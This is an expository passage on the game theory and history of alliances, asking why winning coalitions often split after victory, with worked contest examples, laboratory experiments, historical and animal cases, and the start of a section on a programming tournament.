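Ada gains because her gift draws Ben's boats away from her. In this game, a gift helps both players only if it goes from the one with more resources per unit of prize to the one with less. The opponent's strength must also fall within a range, here about 7.6 to 15.2 boats. If Ben has fewer, he already sends them all against Fay, so a gift can't divert any more from Ada. If he has more, Ada loses more by giving up the boats than she gains from the diversion.

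Hakobyan and colleagues show that in this example some gift is sure to help both players even if they know Ben's strength only to within 20 per cent, but not if they know it only to within 40 per cent.

Fay could also give up some landing places and let Ada contest them. In *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (Shah and Marden, 2026), transferring only resources or only contests helps both players only in some games, but combining the two can help both in almost all games. If the players care only about their combined payoff, either kind of transfer is enough. In the example, the best total is about 15.1, compared with 12.2 without a transfer. They can reach it by moving 4.7 boats from Ada to Fay or places worth 6.5 from Fay to Ada, because either transfer leaves both with the same number of boats per unit of prize.

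Díaz-García, Bullo and Marden (2024), in *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games*, found the same effect in lottery contests, where the higher bid does not always win. In their example, a player with 6 units competes for a prize worth 2, and a player with 1 unit competes for a prize worth 10, both against the same opponent, who has 6 units. When the richer player gives the other one unit, the opponent cuts its spending against her by half, and her payoff rises from 1.77 to 1.86. The recipient's rises from 1.61 to 2.63. They also proved that such gifts can help both players even when the two compete directly with each other, provided that other rivalries also connect them.

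In these results, players who face a common opponent have a selfish reason to support each other, but the results may make balancing look easier than it is. The game ends after the opponent sees the gift and responds, so Fay never has a chance to use Ada's boats against Ada, and Ada doesn't have to worry about making Fay strong.

### Victory, settlement and stalemate

Many models of war allow only a decisive victory. In Powell's simplest model, a war ends with one state eliminated and the other holding all the territory. Real wars can also end in a *settlement*, which leaves the loser with some strength and some of the prize, or continue as a *stalemate*, in which neither side can beat the other.

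Even a coalition that wins decisively becomes dominant only if it is still stronger than everyone who stayed out. If Ben's side had started with 21 boats against Ada and Emil's 20, it would have won with about 6 left. Fay, who stayed out and had 10, would then have been the strongest player on the river.

Powell noted that, as in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, a side may also fight rather than settle to escape the long-run cost of arming against its rival, even if no shift in power is coming. In an even fight under the square law, however, the two sides stay equal as their losses mount, so each would do better to stop early if it could trust the other not to rearm.

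The length of past wars gives some idea of how often a quick victory or an early settlement is possible. Powell cites figures for 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, which lasted about 15 months on average. Only 13, or 17 per cent, lasted three years or more. Civil wars are much longer. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

These figures can't show how often one side wins outright, because a short war may have ended in conquest or in a deal. But in the long civil wars, neither side won quickly and no early settlement held. After so much fighting, both sides should have known each other's strength fairly well, which suggests that mistrust of any settlement kept many of these wars going.

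The type of ending also affects whether the winners still have a common enemy. If Ben, Cato and Dora settle for most of the landing places, Ada and Emil keep some of their boats, and the three still have to guard against them together. If the three win outright, they no longer face that threat.

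## Why does victory weaken the bond between the winners?

A war can weaken the winners in two ways. It can exhaust the whole coalition, leaving Ben, Cato and Dora all with fewer boats, or it can reduce one member's bargaining power because the others no longer need that member's help.

Exhaustion can help keep winners together, because their losses make it riskier to expel an ally when an undamaged neutral is nearby. In the previous section, Ben, Cato and Dora beat Ada and Emil by 30 boats to 20 and had about 22 left. If they shared the losses equally, each now has about 7.5 boats, while Fay, who stayed out, still has 10. Ben and Cato can hold off Fay alone with their combined 15. But if they expel Dora and she joins Fay, they face more than 17. Before the war, the same split would have been 20 boats against 20.

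Victory can also weaken the bond by reducing an ally's bargaining power. Suppose that Dora has 2 boats, Cato 4 and Ben 7, and that they are allied against Ada and Emil, who have 12 between them. Suppose also that the larger fleet always wins without losing a boat. The three allies have 13 boats, so they win only if all of them come, which makes Dora's 2 boats as necessary as Ben's 7.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, measures this. Members join one at a time in random order, and the one whose arrival turns a losing side into a winning one gets all the credit. A member's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Before the war, the last member to arrive always completes the winning side. Each of the three is last in two of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/3.

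After the victory, the three have only one another as rivals. Ben's 7 boats outnumber the other two fleets combined, so he gets the credit in every order. The values are now 0 for Dora, 0 for Cato and 1 for Ben. Dora and Cato have as many boats as before, but those boats are no longer needed because the enemy is gone.

This shift depends on how unequal the winners are. If their fleets were 3, 4 and 5 and the enemy had 10, it would again take all three to win. Afterwards any two could defeat the third, so each would still have a value of 1/3.

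### The alliance formation puzzle

If Cato can foresee what will happen after the victory, he may wonder why he should join. Economists call this the *alliance formation puzzle*. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) analysed it in *Brothers in arms* for a lottery contest with three players, two of whom may fight as allies.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cato compete for a prize worth 100. If they fight separately, each does best to spend 22.2 and wins a third of the time. Each one's expected gain is then 33.3 − 22.2 = 11.1, a ninth of the prize.

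Now let Ben and Cato pool their efforts against Ada. Each player adds effort until one more unit would bring back exactly one unit in expected winnings. If X is the allies' total effort, Y is Ada's, v is what victory is worth to each ally, and V is what it is worth to Ada, this gives

Yv/(X + Y)² = 1 for each ally, and XV/(X + Y)² = 1 for Ada.

Dividing one equation by the other gives X/Y = v/V, so the allies win with probability v/(v + V). Their chance depends on the value of victory to a single ally, rather than to both combined, because Ben bears the burden of his own effort and ignores what it does for Cato.

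If the allies have agreed to split the prize, v is 50 and they win one time in three. Together they spend 11.1 against Ada's 22.2. Each ally can expect 33.3/2 − 11.1/2 = 11.1, the same as he would get alone. If they have to fight each other after winning, each will spend 25 on that contest, like the two equal contenders in the first section. Victory is then worth only 25 to each, so they win one time in five.

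| | Chance that Ben or Cato wins | Expected gain for Ben and for Cato | Expected gain for Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fight separately | 67% | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Ben and Cato ally and split the prize | 33% | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| Ben and Cato ally, then fight each other | 20% | 3 | 64 |

The alliance does reduce waste, but Ada gets all the benefit. Even the possibility of a quarrel lowers what Ben and Cato can expect, to 6.5 each if they think they are as likely to fight as to share. If they could bind themselves to share the prize and to fight as one person would, each would get 12.5, only slightly more than by fighting alone.

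Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, tested whether the puzzle disappears when players differ in strength. They also assumed that each further unit of effort is harder than the last, which favours allies because they can split the work. Even so, in their numerical results, an alliance that must end in a fight between the partners never benefits them both, and always benefits the outsider. By their formulas, with three equal players and a prize worth 100, an alliance cuts each partner's expected gain from about 22 to 15 and raises the outsider's to 41. They also let two equally strong players partly approve of each other's aims, and found that the pair would still not ally unless they agreed completely.

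Earlier models that took each player's effort as given reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose each player has 10 boats and, as under the square law, a side's strength is the square of its number of boats. Two allies beat the third player four times in five and then have an even chance against each other, so each wins the prize 40 per cent of the time instead of 33. Bloch calls such an advantage a synergy, and in the three-player models he surveyed, two players have no reason to ally without one. Esteban and Sákovics argue that free-riding can cancel the synergy once players choose how much effort to make. They also mention a military model by Emerson Niou and Guofu Tan in which countries can sign non-aggression pacts and the winners share the loser's resources. Its results are almost the opposite of theirs.

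The puzzle is also less severe if the winners have limited resources for fighting each other. Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, showed that spending limits of an intermediate size can make alliances worthwhile. They used an all-pay auction, a contest in which the side that spends more always wins and both sides lose what they spent. Without limits, two equal winners competing for a prize worth 100 would spend 100 between them on average. If neither could spend more than 30, both would spend 30 and each would gain 20 on average. So exhaustion may help an alliance in a second way, by leaving its members with too little to spend on a ruinous fight. The survey *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* also considers efforts that make an ally's efforts more productive, the exchange of information between allies, and favouritism towards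 one's own group.

The calculation changes again if the other side is also an alliance. Suppose Ada and Emil fight as a pair against Ben and Cato, and the winning pair then fight each other for the prize of 100. Each player has an expected payoff of 9.4, compared with 6.25 if all four fought separately, because both pairs suffer from free-riding and neither can exploit the other's weakness. But if Ben and Cato split up while Ada and Emil stayed together, Ada and Emil would gain too little from fighting to take part, and Ben and Cato would get 25 each. The two alliances last only if each pair expects its own break-up to lead to the other's.

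### The size principle

Ben and Cato may have a reason to expel Dora even if all three contributed equally. In 1962 the political scientist William Riker proposed a *size principle*, which says that players in a zero-sum situation form coalitions just large enough, as far as they can tell, to be sure of winning. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always another's loss. Suppose that six traders own goods worth 20 each and that any four of them can take everything the others have:

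- Four winners take 40 from two losers and gain 10 each.
- Five winners take 20 from one loser and gain 4 each.
- Six winners have nobody left to rob and gain nothing.

This is the sense in which Riker held that a coalition of everyone is worth nothing. His principle also explains why victory can weaken an alliance. If Fay stays out and fleets are equal, it takes three of the five other traders to form a majority. Once Ada and Emil are gone, two of the remaining three are enough. Ben, Cato and Dora were the smallest possible majority during the war, but now they have one more member than a majority needs.

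The smallest winning coalition may not last either, as Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1974. In the example, the two losers can offer two of the four winners 15 each to change sides. The new coalition takes 40 from the two traders left behind, which leaves 5 each for the former losers. All four members are better off than before, and the two new losers can then make a similar offer. The same thing can happen after the war. If Ben and Cato expel Dora from a division of 100 and take 50 each, she can offer Cato 60 and keep 40. She can do this only if she still has enough boats to be a useful partner, so Ben and Cato have a reason to destroy her fleet as well as take her share.

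Players may also want a spare member in case somebody doesn't turn up. Suppose each trader has a 10 per cent chance of missing the raid, four must come for it to succeed, and each raider loses the 20 he or she owns if it fails. A coalition of four then loses 0.3 per member on average, while a coalition of five gains 2.

A more basic objection is that few situations are zero-sum. If three players share a prize of 100 without a contest, each gets 33.3 instead of 11.1, so here a coalition of everyone is worth more than any other, the reverse of Riker's conclusion. Trade further increases the losses from expelling someone. The size principle seems most useful for the narrower question of how winners divide something fixed, such as the landing places they have just captured. It is much less useful for deciding whether they should keep trading with Dora.

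### When players foresee the next purge

Cato might help Ben expel Dora and then be expelled himself. In 2008 Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built a model of coalitions around this risk. Any group with more than half of the current members' total strength can expel the rest. Expelled players never return, and nobody can make a binding promise not to expel anyone else.

A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no smaller group inside it is both strong enough to expel the others and self-enforcing itself. The definition is recursive, so one has to apply it to the smallest groups first. A single player is self-enforcing because there is nobody left to expel. A coalition of two players with unequal strength is not, because the stronger can expel the weaker.

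Take four players with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. Their total is 22, so a group needs more than 11 to win. The first three have 12 between them and can expel the fourth. They then stay together:

- If 4 and 5 expel 3, then 5 will expel 4, so 4 refuses.
- If 3 and 5 expel 4, then 5 will expel 3, so 3 refuses.
- If 3 and 4 expel 5, then 4 will expel 3, so 3 refuses.

In each possible plot, the weaker plotter would be the next victim. The strongest player can't save itself by finding partners among the other three, because it outweighs any two of them combined and would expel them in turn.

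With strengths of 2, 4, 7 and 12, players who look ahead won't carry out even the first purge, so all four stay. The first three have 13 out of 25, enough to expel the fourth, but the player with 7 could then expel the players with 2 and 4, so those two won't join. The player with 12 can't find willing partners either, because after the purge it could expel whichever one or two players remained with it. The strengths are the same as in the Shapley example, where Dora and Cato won the war for Ben and lost their bargaining power as a result, whereas in this model they would have refused to fight.

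So mistrust among potential winners can keep the peace. Making Ben more trustworthy could start a war, because Dora and Cato would join him if they believed he would share the spoils.

The result also depends on small differences in strength. If Ben, Cato and Dora have 10 boats each, two of them can expel the third and then keep each other in check, because neither has more than half. But if they have 9, 10 and 11, the stronger member of any pair could expel the weaker, so nobody wants to be the weaker one and all three stay. When strengths are nearly but not exactly equal, coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing, where each size is one more than twice the last. A group of four such players would shrink to three, and a group of seven would stay together. Real alliances probably won't follow this pattern closely, since it depends on players knowing one another's strength precisely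 and on a bare majority always winning.

Bloch describes an older model by Niou and Peter Ordeshook in which, with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the player with 10 survives, whereas in the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin the other three expel it. In the older model, too, a coalition with a majority can seize the other countries' resources, but a threatened country can respond with an offer of its own. A country survives if and only if it is *essential*, meaning that it belongs to at least one winning coalition that needs all its members. The player with 10 is essential because no player has a majority alone, but it forms one with any other player.

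The strongest player can protect itself by giving away some of its strength in one of the two models, but not in the 2008 model. Suppose four players have 10, 5, 4 and 3 boats, and the strongest gives 3 to the player with 4, so that both have 7. With 14 of the 22 boats, they can expel the other two players, and neither can then expel its partner. If winners share the spoils in proportion to strength, the recipient gets half, instead of the third it would get by staying with the players who have 3 and 5. Giving up its advantage makes the strongest player a credible partner, which a promise alone couldn't do. The 2008 model's prediction that the weaker three will combine against the strongest is therefore much less secure where players can transfer strength.

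### Cohesion against a common enemy

In these models, allies cooperate only while it benefits them. In 1908, the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that fighting an enemy also changes how the members of a group regard one another. In peacetime they can leave their differences unresolved, but war forces them so close together that they must either get along or part. He concluded that complete victory is not always good for a group, because it removes some of the pressure that held the members together.

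In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser developed the idea that outside conflict unites a group, but he set two conditions. Members must already have some attachment to the group and think it worth preserving, and they must see the threat as directed at all of them, not just some. If either condition fails, an outside conflict may split the group. Coser expected that people who combine only for a practical purpose would usually form a temporary coalition rather than a lasting group.

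The traders' alliance fits neither of Coser's conditions well. Ada's quarrel was with Ben. Cato and Dora had no common institution or identity to defend. They might still have grown closer by fighting side by side, but the conditions give little reason to expect it.

Ke and colleagues cite Muzafer Sherif's 1961 research, in which rivalry with another group was important for solidarity within a group. They leave open whether this solidarity comes from the enemy or from norms about how to treat an ally. If it comes from the enemy, it should fade when the enemy is gone, whereas a norm against attacking one's comrades could outlast the war.

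The lottery contest shows how much this might matter. Suppose that during the war Ben and Cato each value the other's winnings half as much as their own, and will split a prize of 100. Victory is now worth 75 to each, so they try harder and win 43 per cent of the time instead of 33. Each ends up with 12.2 on average, slightly more than the 11.1 he would get by fighting alone. If they have to fight each other afterwards, each spends 12.5 on the second contest if they still feel the same way, but 25 if the feeling ended when the enemy was defeated.

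### What can keep the winners together

Winners' simplest reason to stay together is that they still gain from one another. In the contest for a prize of 100, an alliance that shared peacefully was worth the same to Ben and Cato as fighting alone. If winning together also brings each of them future trade worth 10, the value of victory to each rises from 50 to 60, and his expected gain from the alliance rises from 11.1 to 15.5.

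Continuing trade can also protect Dora, for the same reason as in Jackson and Nei's model, as long as she doesn't own too much. Suppose Ben and Cato could expel her and divide her share of the landing places, worth 30. Each would gain 15 once and lose the 3 a week he earns from trading with her. They leave her alone if

3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 15,

which requires a discount factor of at least 5/6. If her share were worth only 6, a discount factor of 1/2 would be enough. An equal division of the spoils may look like the best way to satisfy Dora, but a smaller share makes her less tempting to rob. And if Fay would stop trading with anyone who betrayed an ally, Ben and Cato have more to lose, much as Ada did when several partners threatened to punish her together.

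A new enemy can restore the bargaining power that Dora and Cato lost, but how much it restores depends on its strength. The table uses the earlier fleets of 2, 4 and 7 and shows each winner's Shapley value against different opponents.

| Opponent's boats | Dora (2) | Cato (4) | Ben (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

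Against 8 boats, Ben needs either Dora or Cato, so both have some value to him. Against 10 boats, he needs Cato, and Dora's 2 boats make no difference. A stronger threat can therefore make a small ally less useful.

The winners therefore have different views about how the war should end. Ben would like Ada and Emil destroyed. Dora and Cato would do better if the war stopped while Ada and Emil still had 8 boats, because Ben would then still need at least one of his allies. Dora and Cato may also be tempted to exaggerate the danger from a defeated enemy.

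Institutions can help if they settle the division of the spoils before the fighting starts and the winners cannot easily ignore them later. In Ke and colleagues' example, a reliable agreement to share raises each ally's expected gain from 3 to 11.1. Agreeing on a rule is also difficult, however, because an alliance may lose the war under the rule that best preserves harmony. Members have more reason to fight hard when their shares are proportional to effort than when an equal split lets them free-ride. Bloch reports that when two groups of equal size compete, both choose proportional shares although both would be better off with equal ones.

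The two pairs from earlier, competing for a prize of 100, show why. The figures are each member's expected gain, with Ben and Cato's pair first.

| | Ada and Emil split equally | Ada and Emil share by effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben and Cato split equally** | 18.75, 18.75 | 0, 25 |
| **Ben and Cato share by effort** | 25, 0 | 6.25, 6.25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the alliances. Under the harsher rule, each member gains only what they would have gained in a four-way fight, so competition with the other pair leaves the partners little reason to value each other.

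A rule that makes expulsion harder can leave the weakest winner less safe. Suppose winners with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 agree that an expulsion needs more than two-thirds of their total strength. The winners with 4 and 5 together have 9 of the 12 units, which is enough to expel 3. Once they are alone, 5 cannot expel 4, so 4 can safely join in expelling 3. If an expulsion needed just over half of the total strength, 5 could expel 4 once 3 was gone, so 4 would not help expel 3 and all three would stay.

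No outside authority would enforce such a rule among the river traders, but a strong advantage for defenders would have the same effect, because a two-thirds majority has more than twice the strength of everyone else. Defences that protect Ben and Cato from each other can therefore endanger Dora.

The winners also have to decide what to do with any captured boats, which bring in money and change who can expel whom. If three traders with 3, 4 and 5 boats capture another 10, the strongest can take up to 6 without having more boats than the other two combined. If he takes 7, he has 12 boats against their 10 and no longer needs either of them.

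## Do winning coalitions in fact break up?

If Ben and Cato expect to fight each other over the prize, they should put less effort into fighting Ada. If fighting side by side makes people loyal, Ben and Cato should go easier on each other afterwards than two strangers would. Ke and colleagues tested both predictions in *Brothers in arms*, the source of the previous section's theory on the alliance formation puzzle.

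### Former allies in the laboratory

In this experiment, two allied students compete with a single opponent for a prize of 450 tokens. Each player can spend up to 250 tokens, and a lottery decides the contest. In one version, allies who win split the prize equally. In another, they compete with each other for the whole prize in a second contest. In a third, two students with no shared history compete for 450 tokens, to show how hard strangers fight.

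For a prize of 450, the previous section's formulas predict that allies who will share it if they win spend 50 tokens in total, while their opponent spends 100. If the allies would instead have to fight each other for the prize, the predictions fall to 18 and 72. In a one-against-one contest, the formulas predict that each player spends 112.5 tokens, whether the two are former allies or strangers.

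The published results support the first prediction. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), allies who knew they would share together spent half as much as the single player, as the theory predicts. Allies who expected a fight spent even less. Ke and colleagues also found that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did, which contradicts the second prediction.

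That last result may not be robust. In a 2010 discussion paper on the same question, with 240 students, Ke and colleagues found no significant difference between former allies and strangers, though the comparison was weak because only 24 of the students played as strangers. Allies in that version also did not hold back when they had a later fight ahead of them. After the game, 38 per cent of the former allies said they had tried to keep their spending low for both players' sake, compared with 17 per cent of the strangers, but the two groups spent about the same. The only finding common to both versions is that a shared victory did not make the allies gentler.

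Neither version let the winners choose between sharing and fighting, but *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013; final version 2015) did. In its experiment, 282 students played 24 rounds, and the computer randomly reshuffled partners each round. After a victory, each ally chose either to split the prize or to compete for all of it. If only one of them wanted to compete, the contest went ahead nine times in ten.

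An equal split gave each ally 225 tokens, while a contest was worth 225 − 112.5 = 112.5, so nobody should have chosen to fight. In a second version, the computer picked one ally after the victory to receive 70 per cent of the prize in a peaceful split, and the other received 30 per cent. Even the smaller share, 135 tokens, was worth more than a contest.

| Version | Winners who chose to fight | Winning alliances that fought |
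|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70/30 split | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal split, with secret declarations beforehand | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal split, with public declarations beforehand | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Former allies spent more on fighting each other than the theory predicts, an average of 165 tokens each, which left them an expected gain of only 60. Many players gave up a claim to 135 tokens in order to fight. Ke and colleagues suggest that players cared about how they did compared with their partner as well as about the money.

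Players who had spent more than their partners against the common enemy were also more likely to choose a fight, by about 5 percentage points for a gap of 50 tokens. They may have felt entitled to the prize, or wanted to punish their partners for spending less.

Allies seem to have foreseen the trouble an unequal split would cause. Each spent about 54 tokens against the opponent when the split was equal and about 17 fewer when it was unequal, even though, before the victory, both had the same chance of getting the larger share.

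In the last two versions, allies declared before the first contest whether they meant to split or fight. These declarations were not binding and did not significantly change how often alliances fought. When partners could see the declarations, 89 per cent of players promised to split, compared with 81 per cent when the declarations were secret. About one winner in ten broke a public promise to split, roughly twice the rate for secret promises. Players spent about 31 tokens less on the common cause when their partner publicly announced a fight. So Cato learns little from Ben's promise to share the landing places, but gives Ben less help if Ben announces that he won't share them.

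Partners in this experiment were anonymous and had no future together, so the threats that sustain cooperation in repeated games could not restrain them. Even so, three in four winning alliances shared the prize peacefully when the shares were equal. But sharing the prize also ended the round, so nobody had to keep trusting a partner who might attack later.

Larger coalitions could be more fragile. If 13.6 per cent of members want a fight and any one of them can start it, a coalition of three will fight about 36 per cent of the time and a coalition of five about 52 per cent.

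### The victors of 1815, 1918 and 1945

Riker cited the great alliances that won the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars as evidence for his size principle. The members of all three quarrelled after their victories. Whether the alliances broke up depends on whether a break-up means a quarrel, the end of cooperation or a war between former allies.

After Napoleon's first abdication in 1814, the victors met in Vienna and fell out over Poland and Saxony. In January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against their allies Russia and Prussia. This resembles Shepsle's example, in which the losers bid for the support of some of the winners. But the two sides agreed on a division of the territories in February, before Napoleon's escape from Elba could have reunited them. They renewed their alliance after Waterloo, and no two of the four fought each other until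 Britain went to war with Russia in 1854, so it is hard to call this a break-up.

The alliance of 1918 broke up faster, but mainly because members left. Russia had already made a separate peace. The United States Senate refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles, and an American promise to defend France lapsed. Ke and colleagues quote a historian who describes how economic cooperation between Britain and France broke down as victory became certain and the two became rivals for German compensation. Britain and France still went to war with Germany as allies in 1939.

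Italy and Japan did attack their former partners, in 1940 and 1941. Both had resented their treatment at the peace conference, much as the players with the 30 per cent share resented theirs. But the attacks came two decades later, after Mussolini had come to power in Italy, so an unfair division of the spoils is at most part of the explanation.

The most serious rupture came after 1945, when the Soviet Union and the Western powers were soon leading hostile blocs. But they had distrusted each other before Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, so the victory may simply have ended a temporary truce. Even closer partners expected their interests to diverge. In January 1941, before the United States had entered the war, instructions for American officers preparing for talks with the British warned: "Never absent from British minds are their postwar interests." Britain and the United States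 nevertheless remained allies. They also brought their defeated enemies into new alliances, with Japan in 1951 and West Germany in 1955, although a coalition shrinking to the minimum needed to win would have had no reason to add them.

The three cases are better evidence that victors quarrel than that they go on to fight each other. But three is a very small sample. Even if victors quarrelled only half the time, there would be a one-in-eight chance of finding quarrels in all three cases.

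### What ends alliances between states

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied a much larger sample of 304 two-state alliances formed from 1816 to 1989. They recorded how each alliance ended as well as how long it lasted.

| Outcome | Alliances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A member broke a major provision or left early | 105 | 35% |
| The members renegotiated their main obligations | 75 | 25% |
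| The alliance reached its scheduled end | 47 | 15% |
| A member lost its independence to an outside power | 33 | 11% |
| The alliance was still in force in 2001, or a new one had taken over the same main obligations | 44 | 14% |

The alliances that ended on schedule were the shortest on average. A short alliance has therefore not necessarily failed, and counting every ending as a betrayal would greatly exaggerate how often allies betray each other.

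Leeds and Savun asked what makes an alliance end early, either by violation or by renegotiation. Victory is likely to change two of the conditions they measured, outside threat and the members' power. They defined the threat to a state as the combined strength of the neighbours and major powers that were not allied with it and had little in common with it in foreign policy. If the threat to either member had fallen by more than 30 per cent since they formed the alliance, the yearly risk of an early end was 62 per cent higher. If either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10 per cent, the risk was 88 per cent higher. A rise or a fall in power counted, because a weaker ally is less useful and a stronger one needs less help.

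In their statistical model these effects multiply, so an alliance that experienced both changes would have about three times the usual risk of ending early. For example, an alliance with a 3 per cent chance of ending early each year has a 74 per cent chance of avoiding an early end for ten years. If the yearly chance rises to 9 per cent, the ten-year chance falls to 39 per cent.

The finding about power is more secure than the one about threat. Leeds and Savun found that it held with a cut-off of either 5 or 30 per cent, while the effect of a falling threat lost statistical significance at other cut-offs. They also found that forming a new alliance with an outsider more than tripled the risk, but they considered this figure misleading, since states may look for new partners because an old alliance is already failing.

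The risk of violation was 62 per cent lower when the agreement also covered non-military matters such as economic cooperation, and 55 per cent lower when the members were democracies. The first result fits the argument that Ben and Cato will hesitate to expel Dora if they profit from trading with her.

The study covers only two-member alliances, most of which had not just won a war together. It also counts leaving an alliance early as a violation, so a violation can be much less serious than a war between allies. The results suggest that the conditions victory creates put alliances under strain, but they don't show how often victorious allies split up.

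### Former allies in civil wars

The winners of a civil war usually have to share a country afterwards. *Conflict among Former Allies after Civil War Settlement* (Licklider and Atlas, 1999) examines four negotiated settlements: Sudan (1972), Zimbabwe (1980), Chad (1987) and Lebanon (1989). In all four, the critical conflict after the settlement was between former allies rather than former enemies.

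In Zimbabwe and Lebanon this conflict again reached the level of civil war. Zimbabwe's two guerrilla movements, led by Robert Mugabe and Joshua Nkomo, had both fought white-minority rule. Mugabe's government then sent troops against Nkomo's supporters, and the two parties merged in 1987. Licklider and Atlas found it ironic that the countries with the most violence between former allies went on to reach new settlements that largely confirmed the old ones. In Sudan the former allies fought each other much less, but the government responded to their conflict by changing its policy. This undermined the settlement, and the original war resumed.

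None of these cases was an outright victory. Licklider and Atlas argue that the compromises in a negotiated settlement make conflict between former allies likely, and a coalition that has destroyed its enemy does not have to make those compromises. So the four cases show that allies can fall out without first becoming dominant. A single member of the coalition may also split. *Causal Pathways of Rebel Defection from Negotiated Settlements* sets out a theory in which rivalries inside a rebel group interact with rivalries between groups to shape what faction leaders stand to gain.

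Congo, then called Zaire, comes closer to the full sequence. In May 1997 rebels under Laurent-Désiré Kabila, with support from Rwanda, Uganda, Angola and other states, overthrew the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko. In July 1998 Kabila ordered the Rwandan troops to leave. In August Rwanda and Uganda backed a rebellion against him, while Angola sent troops to defend him. In their 2016 history of the coalition, Philip Roessler and Harry Verhoeven trace the war to the winners' failure to settle how to share power and to each side's fear that the other would strike first.

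The remaining allies then split during the war, and by 1999 Rwandan and Ugandan troops were fighting each other in the Congolese city of Kisangani. This resembles the chain of purges that Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin described, but the players in their model foresee the later purges and so refuse to start the first. Either the real allies did not look that far ahead, or they feared waiting more than they feared a later split.

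In her 2012 book on alliances in civil wars, Fotini Christia found that armed groups also tend to split after losses. If winners and losers both split, a split after a victory does not by itself show that winning caused it. But her finding is about splits within a group, whereas the Congo coalition's members split from one another. On alliances between groups, Christia is closer to Riker. She argues that groups want to be on the winning side with as few partners as possible to share the gains.

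### NATO after 1991

NATO, the winning coalition in the Cold War, grew after its main opponent collapsed. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and the Soviet Union followed a few months later. NATO then expanded from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024, although under the size principle it should have shed members it no longer needed. Many of the new members had been part of the Warsaw Pact.

NATO probably stayed together partly because it won without a war and captured nothing that its members had to divide. The United States accounted for more than half of the alliance's military spending, so in the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin it could have expelled everyone else and taken the whole prize. But there was no prize, so it would have gained little by expelling them. Members also traded heavily with one another, and most were democracies. Both facts fit Leeds and Savun's findings, although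 their sample did not include alliances as large as NATO.

Another common explanation is that NATO's joint commands and shared planning made it too useful to abandon. Leeds and Savun expected to find this effect in their sample, but alliances requiring more peacetime military coordination were more likely to end in violation. They had no clear explanation, but suggested that some of these alliances may have broken down early in disputes over the coordination itself. NATO was more than forty years old by 1991, well past that early stage.

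NATO went 23 years without an opponent comparable to the Soviet Union before Russia seized Crimea in 2014, which arguably gave it a common enemy again. By comparison, the alliances in Leeds and Savun's sample that had ended by 2001 lasted only about nine years on average. NATO therefore shows that a winning coalition can long outlast its enemy, but it is weaker evidence about coalitions that must divide what they win.

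### Victory and division among the Ngogo chimpanzees

Chimpanzees also band together to attack their neighbours. At Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, one community killed many members of neighbouring groups and took over land. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025) found that the community's females then gave birth more often and that more of their infants survived.

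The Ngogo chimpanzee community had about 200 members and was in the process of splitting permanently by 2018, according to *Effects of infant age and sex, and maternal parity on the interaction of nursing with infant feeding* (2022). *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways* (2025) reports that Ngogo now has two distinct communities.

One case can show that a group may defeat its neighbours and later divide, even without treaties or an agreement over spoils, but not that the victory caused the division. The extra land at first reduced competition for food within the community, which should have made quarrels less likely. More births and surviving infants may eventually have made the community too large to hold together, but a community of that size might have split without any conquest. To separate these explanations, researchers would have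 to compare communities that expanded their territory with communities of similar size that did not.

### Counting the coalitions that lasted

Human coalitions need a similar comparison, because a list of famous break-ups leaves out the coalitions that stayed together. The two Roman triumvirates are well known partly because their members turned on each other soon after taking power. Coalitions whose members shared the prize peacefully are less memorable. Suppose 40 coalitions win wars and 10 of them later fight among themselves. If people remember 8 of those 10 but only 6 of the 30 that stayed peaceful, they will believe that 57 per cent of winning coalitions turn on each other, when the true figure is 25 per cent.

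Another bias works in the opposite direction, because players avoid partners they expect to betray them. The least stable coalitions may therefore never form, and those that win will be more trustworthy than allies chosen at random. Ke and colleagues avoided both biases by assigning partners and recording every victory. But their prize was worth 10 euros, and their players had no enemies or shared history from outside the laboratory.

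To measure how often winning coalitions break up outside the laboratory, researchers would need to list coalitions at victory and follow all of them for the same length of time. They would also need to follow losing coalitions, since Christia's finding and the end of the Warsaw Pact suggest that defeat can divide a coalition at least as much as victory. Leeds and Savun's data come closest to this design because they start from a large set of alliances instead of a list of well-known break-ups.

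The answer would also depend on how long researchers followed each coalition. For example, the coalition that won in 1815 would count as lasting if they followed it for thirty years, but as broken if they followed it for forty.

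## What happened when programs formed alliances in tournaments?

Entrants in a computer tournament write their programs before play begins, and others can often read the code afterwards. This makes it easier to see why a coalition broke up than why the alliances of 1815 or 1945 did.

In 2017 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz described a tournament called the Darwin Game, which he had played in a college class around 2001. He said he was giving the numbers from memory. About 30 students entered programs, and the pool began with 100 copies of each. In every round, the copies met in random pairs and played 102 turns. On each turn, both programs named a number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number; otherwise neither scored. Two programs could share the points fairly if one named 2 while the other named 3 and they swapped every turn, for an average of 2.5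 each.

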